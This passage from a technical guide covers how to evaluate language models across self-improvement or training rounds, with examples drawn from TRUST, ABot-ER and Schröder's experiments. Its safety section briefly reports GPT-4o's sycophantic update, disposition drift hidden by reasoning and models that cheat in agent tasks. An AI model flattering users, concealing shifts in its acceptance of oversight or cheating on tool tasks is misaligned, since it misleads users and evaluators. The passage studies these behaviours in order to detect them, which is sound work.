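If each round is judged on twelve independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm over six rounds is about 97%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This lowers the level for each of the twelve tests in a round to about 0.4%, which widens a five-point margin to more than seven points and makes real losses harder to detect. For routine abilities, it may be better to keep the 5% level as a first alarm and confirm each alarm on fresh questions.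 Signs of a serious safety failure deserve a closer look even when the evidence is weak.

False improvements also accumulate if a team accepts every update with a higher score. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested this greedy rule on agents that revise their own prompts, memory and tools. On average, 45.59% of the accepted updates were worse. Their method, TRUST, reduced this to 2.78% and produced the largest average gain.

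TRUST works like a series of bets that the new version is better. In its simplest form, the evidence starts at 1 and changes with each question:

$$M=\prod_i(1+\eta D_i)$$

$D_i$ is 1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the bet size. If the new version is no better, the probability that $M$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. With $\eta=0.2$, 30 wins and 10 losses bring $M$ to about 25, which is above the 20 needed to pass a single test at the 5% level.

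The full method spreads an error budget over all rounds. If a 5% budget is split equally over six rounds, the first update needs $M$ to reach 120. If it passes, the second needs only 60, because the budget limits the share of accepted updates that are bad. TRUST can also tolerate a small loss and correct for using the same questions repeatedly. The updates in these experiments did not change the model's weights, but the same method could apply to the few, expensive decisions between training rounds. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes a related approach that remains valid even if the judge changes during testing.

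Statistical corrections cannot fix a biased choice of questions. Schröder's original exam consisted of 889 programs that the starting model had failed to predict. After one round, four training runs raised the number of correct answers from 12 to between 92 and 131. Accuracy on a fresh exam of 2,340 programs barely changed after the first round, from 8.3% to 8.7%, but reached 16.7% after the third. A test exaggerates later progress if its questions were chosen because the anchor fails them, and it exaggerates later losses if they were chosen because the anchor gets them right. A team therefore needs a frozen test for comparing rounds and a supply of unused questions for checking that the frozen test is still valid.

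### ABot-ER's perfect score

*ABot-ER* reported a score of 100 on the interactive planning test EB-ALFRED in its third round. Scores on the other two planning tests did not improve comparably, so the developers investigated and found two separate problems.

The score came from a summary the evaluation software wrote when only 12 of the 300 episodes had results, all of them successes. A later stage reused that summary instead of recalculating the score. Over all 300 episodes, the same checkpoint scored 27. If each episode had an independent 27% chance of success, twelve successes in a row would happen about once in seven million tries, so the first twelve results were not a representative sample. Successful episodes may have finished sooner, while failed ones ran until they reached a limit.

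The second problem was that the training data contained test material, so the developers removed 23,565 records and restarted from the pre-trained model. Neither 100 nor 27 is a valid result for the third round, because even the recalculated score came from a model that had trained on test material.

The developers then required complete results for acceptance and banned the reuse of old summaries. Their contamination checks still have gaps. Their index for detecting near-identical images and videos covered only 57.72% of the media files in the final two training sets. They found no overlap between these files and the test media, but they list the remaining files as a risk.

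### What benchmark scores miss

A team can count every word and short phrase in thousands of answers from the new model and the anchor, then list those whose frequency has risen most. OpenAI's goblin diagnosis came too late for GPT-5.5 and depended on a researcher noticing the word. An automatic list doesn't depend on someone noticing, and it can reveal smaller changes than reading can. If a phrase appears in 0.1% of answers and its rate doubles, the count in 100,000 answers rises from about 100 to 200, far more than chance would explain. Both models must answer the same prompts, because a change of topic also changes the words.

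**Variety.** Sampling several answers to each prompt shows whether the model is using fewer methods or styles. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends distinguishing variety lost because wrong answers were removed from variety lost among correct answers. The simplest way to do this is to measure variety among correct answers only. For maths and code, the team can also compare the share of problems solved on one attempt with the share solved in at least one of many attempts, since the second can fall while the first rises.

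**Safety.** A single safety score can hide a change in one kind of behaviour. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned small models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour stayed the same, even though the models' self-interest and acceptance of human oversight had changed.

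Kaplan also found that reasoning can hide a change in a model's behaviour. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, it looked no different from a model trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Safety tests therefore need to cover both modes. They should also include harmless requests, to catch a model that refuses too much, and agent tasks, because a model can behave well in chat and still cheat when it works with tools.

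**Human review.** Reviewers can notice a problem that nobody has written a test for, but this helps only if their concerns can delay a release. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic (too eager to flatter and agree). Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before deployment and released the update because evaluations and user trials looked good. It withdrew the update after three days, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

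That was a rollback after release, but the same conflict can arise between training rounds. When reviewers dislike a model that scores well, the team can turn their complaint into a new test and run it on the anchor, the previous model and the new one. If the new model does worse, the team has a reason to reject it and can reuse the test in later rounds.

### Finding out what caused a change

If both the base model and the data change in one round, two extra training runs can separate their effects. Suppose the four combinations have these scores:

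| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 60 | 63 |
| New base model | 66 | 71 |

The total gain is 11 points. The new base model adds 6 points with the old data, and the new data add 3 with the old base model. The other 2 appear only when the team changes both. Nvidia's report on Nemotron-4 doesn't include scores for the two mixed pairings, the new base model with the old data and the old base model with the new data. The same design works for a change of judge if the old and new judges each select a dataset from the same candidates.

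A single pass on the final data tests whether the new model needs the earlier training. *ABot-ER* ran a control of this kind, and the single pass nearly matched its chain of six rounds.

Schröder used a different control to test whether improved models write better training data. Each round of the main experiment already trained the base model on all the data so far, so retraining it on the final data would have repeated the last training run. Schröder instead trained a model on an equal number of programs proposed by the original model. This model scored 14.6% on the fresh exam, compared with 16.7% after the three rounds. The 2.1-point difference was inconclusive, so most of the gain may have come from having more data.

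All these controls need the same amount of training and the same method for choosing the final checkpoint. If the model is large, a team may be able to run them only on a smaller version, which can react differently to the data. Even so, a small controlled comparison is better evidence about the cause of an improvement than a large model's rising scores.

### What to record for each example

Tracing a fault requires a record for every generated example, including rejected ones:

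- **Generator:** the exact checkpoint, system prompt and sampling settings.
- **Judge:** its version, instructions, score and reason for accepting or rejecting the example.
- **Round:** when the generator wrote the example, which later runs used it, and how many times.
- **Prompt source:** the original dataset or user group, and the earlier example if this one is a rewrite.

*NeMo Data Designer* (2026) recommends keeping many of these details, including validation scores and dropped examples. *CuratorKIT* (2026) attaches a history to each example that later steps can extend but not overwrite. These records are hard to reconstruct afterwards. For example, *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) found that identifying which model wrote a text is much less reliable once the text has been paraphrased or its style changed.

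Suppose one generator wrote 10% of the examples but 60% of those with an unwanted phrase. The team can compare the judge's scores for that generator's answers with and without the phrase. If answers with the phrase score higher, the team has to correct the judge as well as remove the examples. The team can also use the records to find which models trained on the affected examples and which checkpoint is the latest one that didn't. That checkpoint may still have learned the phrase from other data, so the team needs to test it before anyone uses it.

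Keeping rejected examples helps explain why some kinds of prompts are rare in the accepted data. If a strict filter has removed most answers to hard prompts, for example, the rejected examples will show that the filter caused the shortage.

### Acceptance rules in practice

Few papers publish acceptance rules with numerical limits, and *ABot-ER*'s are among the most detailed. For the last stage of training, its developers allowed the average planning score to fall by at most 0.5 points and the score on each planning test by at most 1. Scores on four other tests could fall by at most 0.7, and the scoring program had to be able to read at least 99.9% of answers in several formats. They ranked the checkpoints that met these limits first by the number of tests on which each one led a fixed set of public models.

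These limits were narrower than the noise in some of the tests. One point on EB-ALFRED is three episodes out of 300. At a success rate of 27%, an equally good checkpoint would exceed the limit more than a third of the time if the two test runs were independent. The limits were also relative to the checkpoint each training run started from, so small permitted losses could add up over several runs.

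Other projects have also gone back. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), a system that improves small models automatically, added 17 examples to fix two remaining errors on a classification test. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, and the system undid the change instead of adding more data to compensate. In *Learning to Fold* (2026), a report on a robot that folds clothes, the developer sometimes returned to a checkpoint from a few days earlier and trained it on everything collected since, including data from the newer checkpoints. This reliably moved the robot past points where continuous training had stalled. Keeping the newer data makes sense when the problem is in the weights, but it would bring the problem back if the data caused it.

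Reports on larger systems give less detail about decisions between rounds. *Qwen-CUA* explains how the best checkpoint was chosen within an RL run, but its main account gives no rule for rejecting a whole round. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers monitoring during training and an alignment assessment before the company used the model internally. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's main alignment test, describes 2,300 simulated sessions per model, scored on about 30 kinds of behaviour. Such a test could also compare successive rounds, but deciding to release or use a finished model is different from deciding to let a checkpoint write the next one's training data. Most developers do not publish their limits for that second decision or the rounds they rejected, so outsiders see mainly the models that passed.
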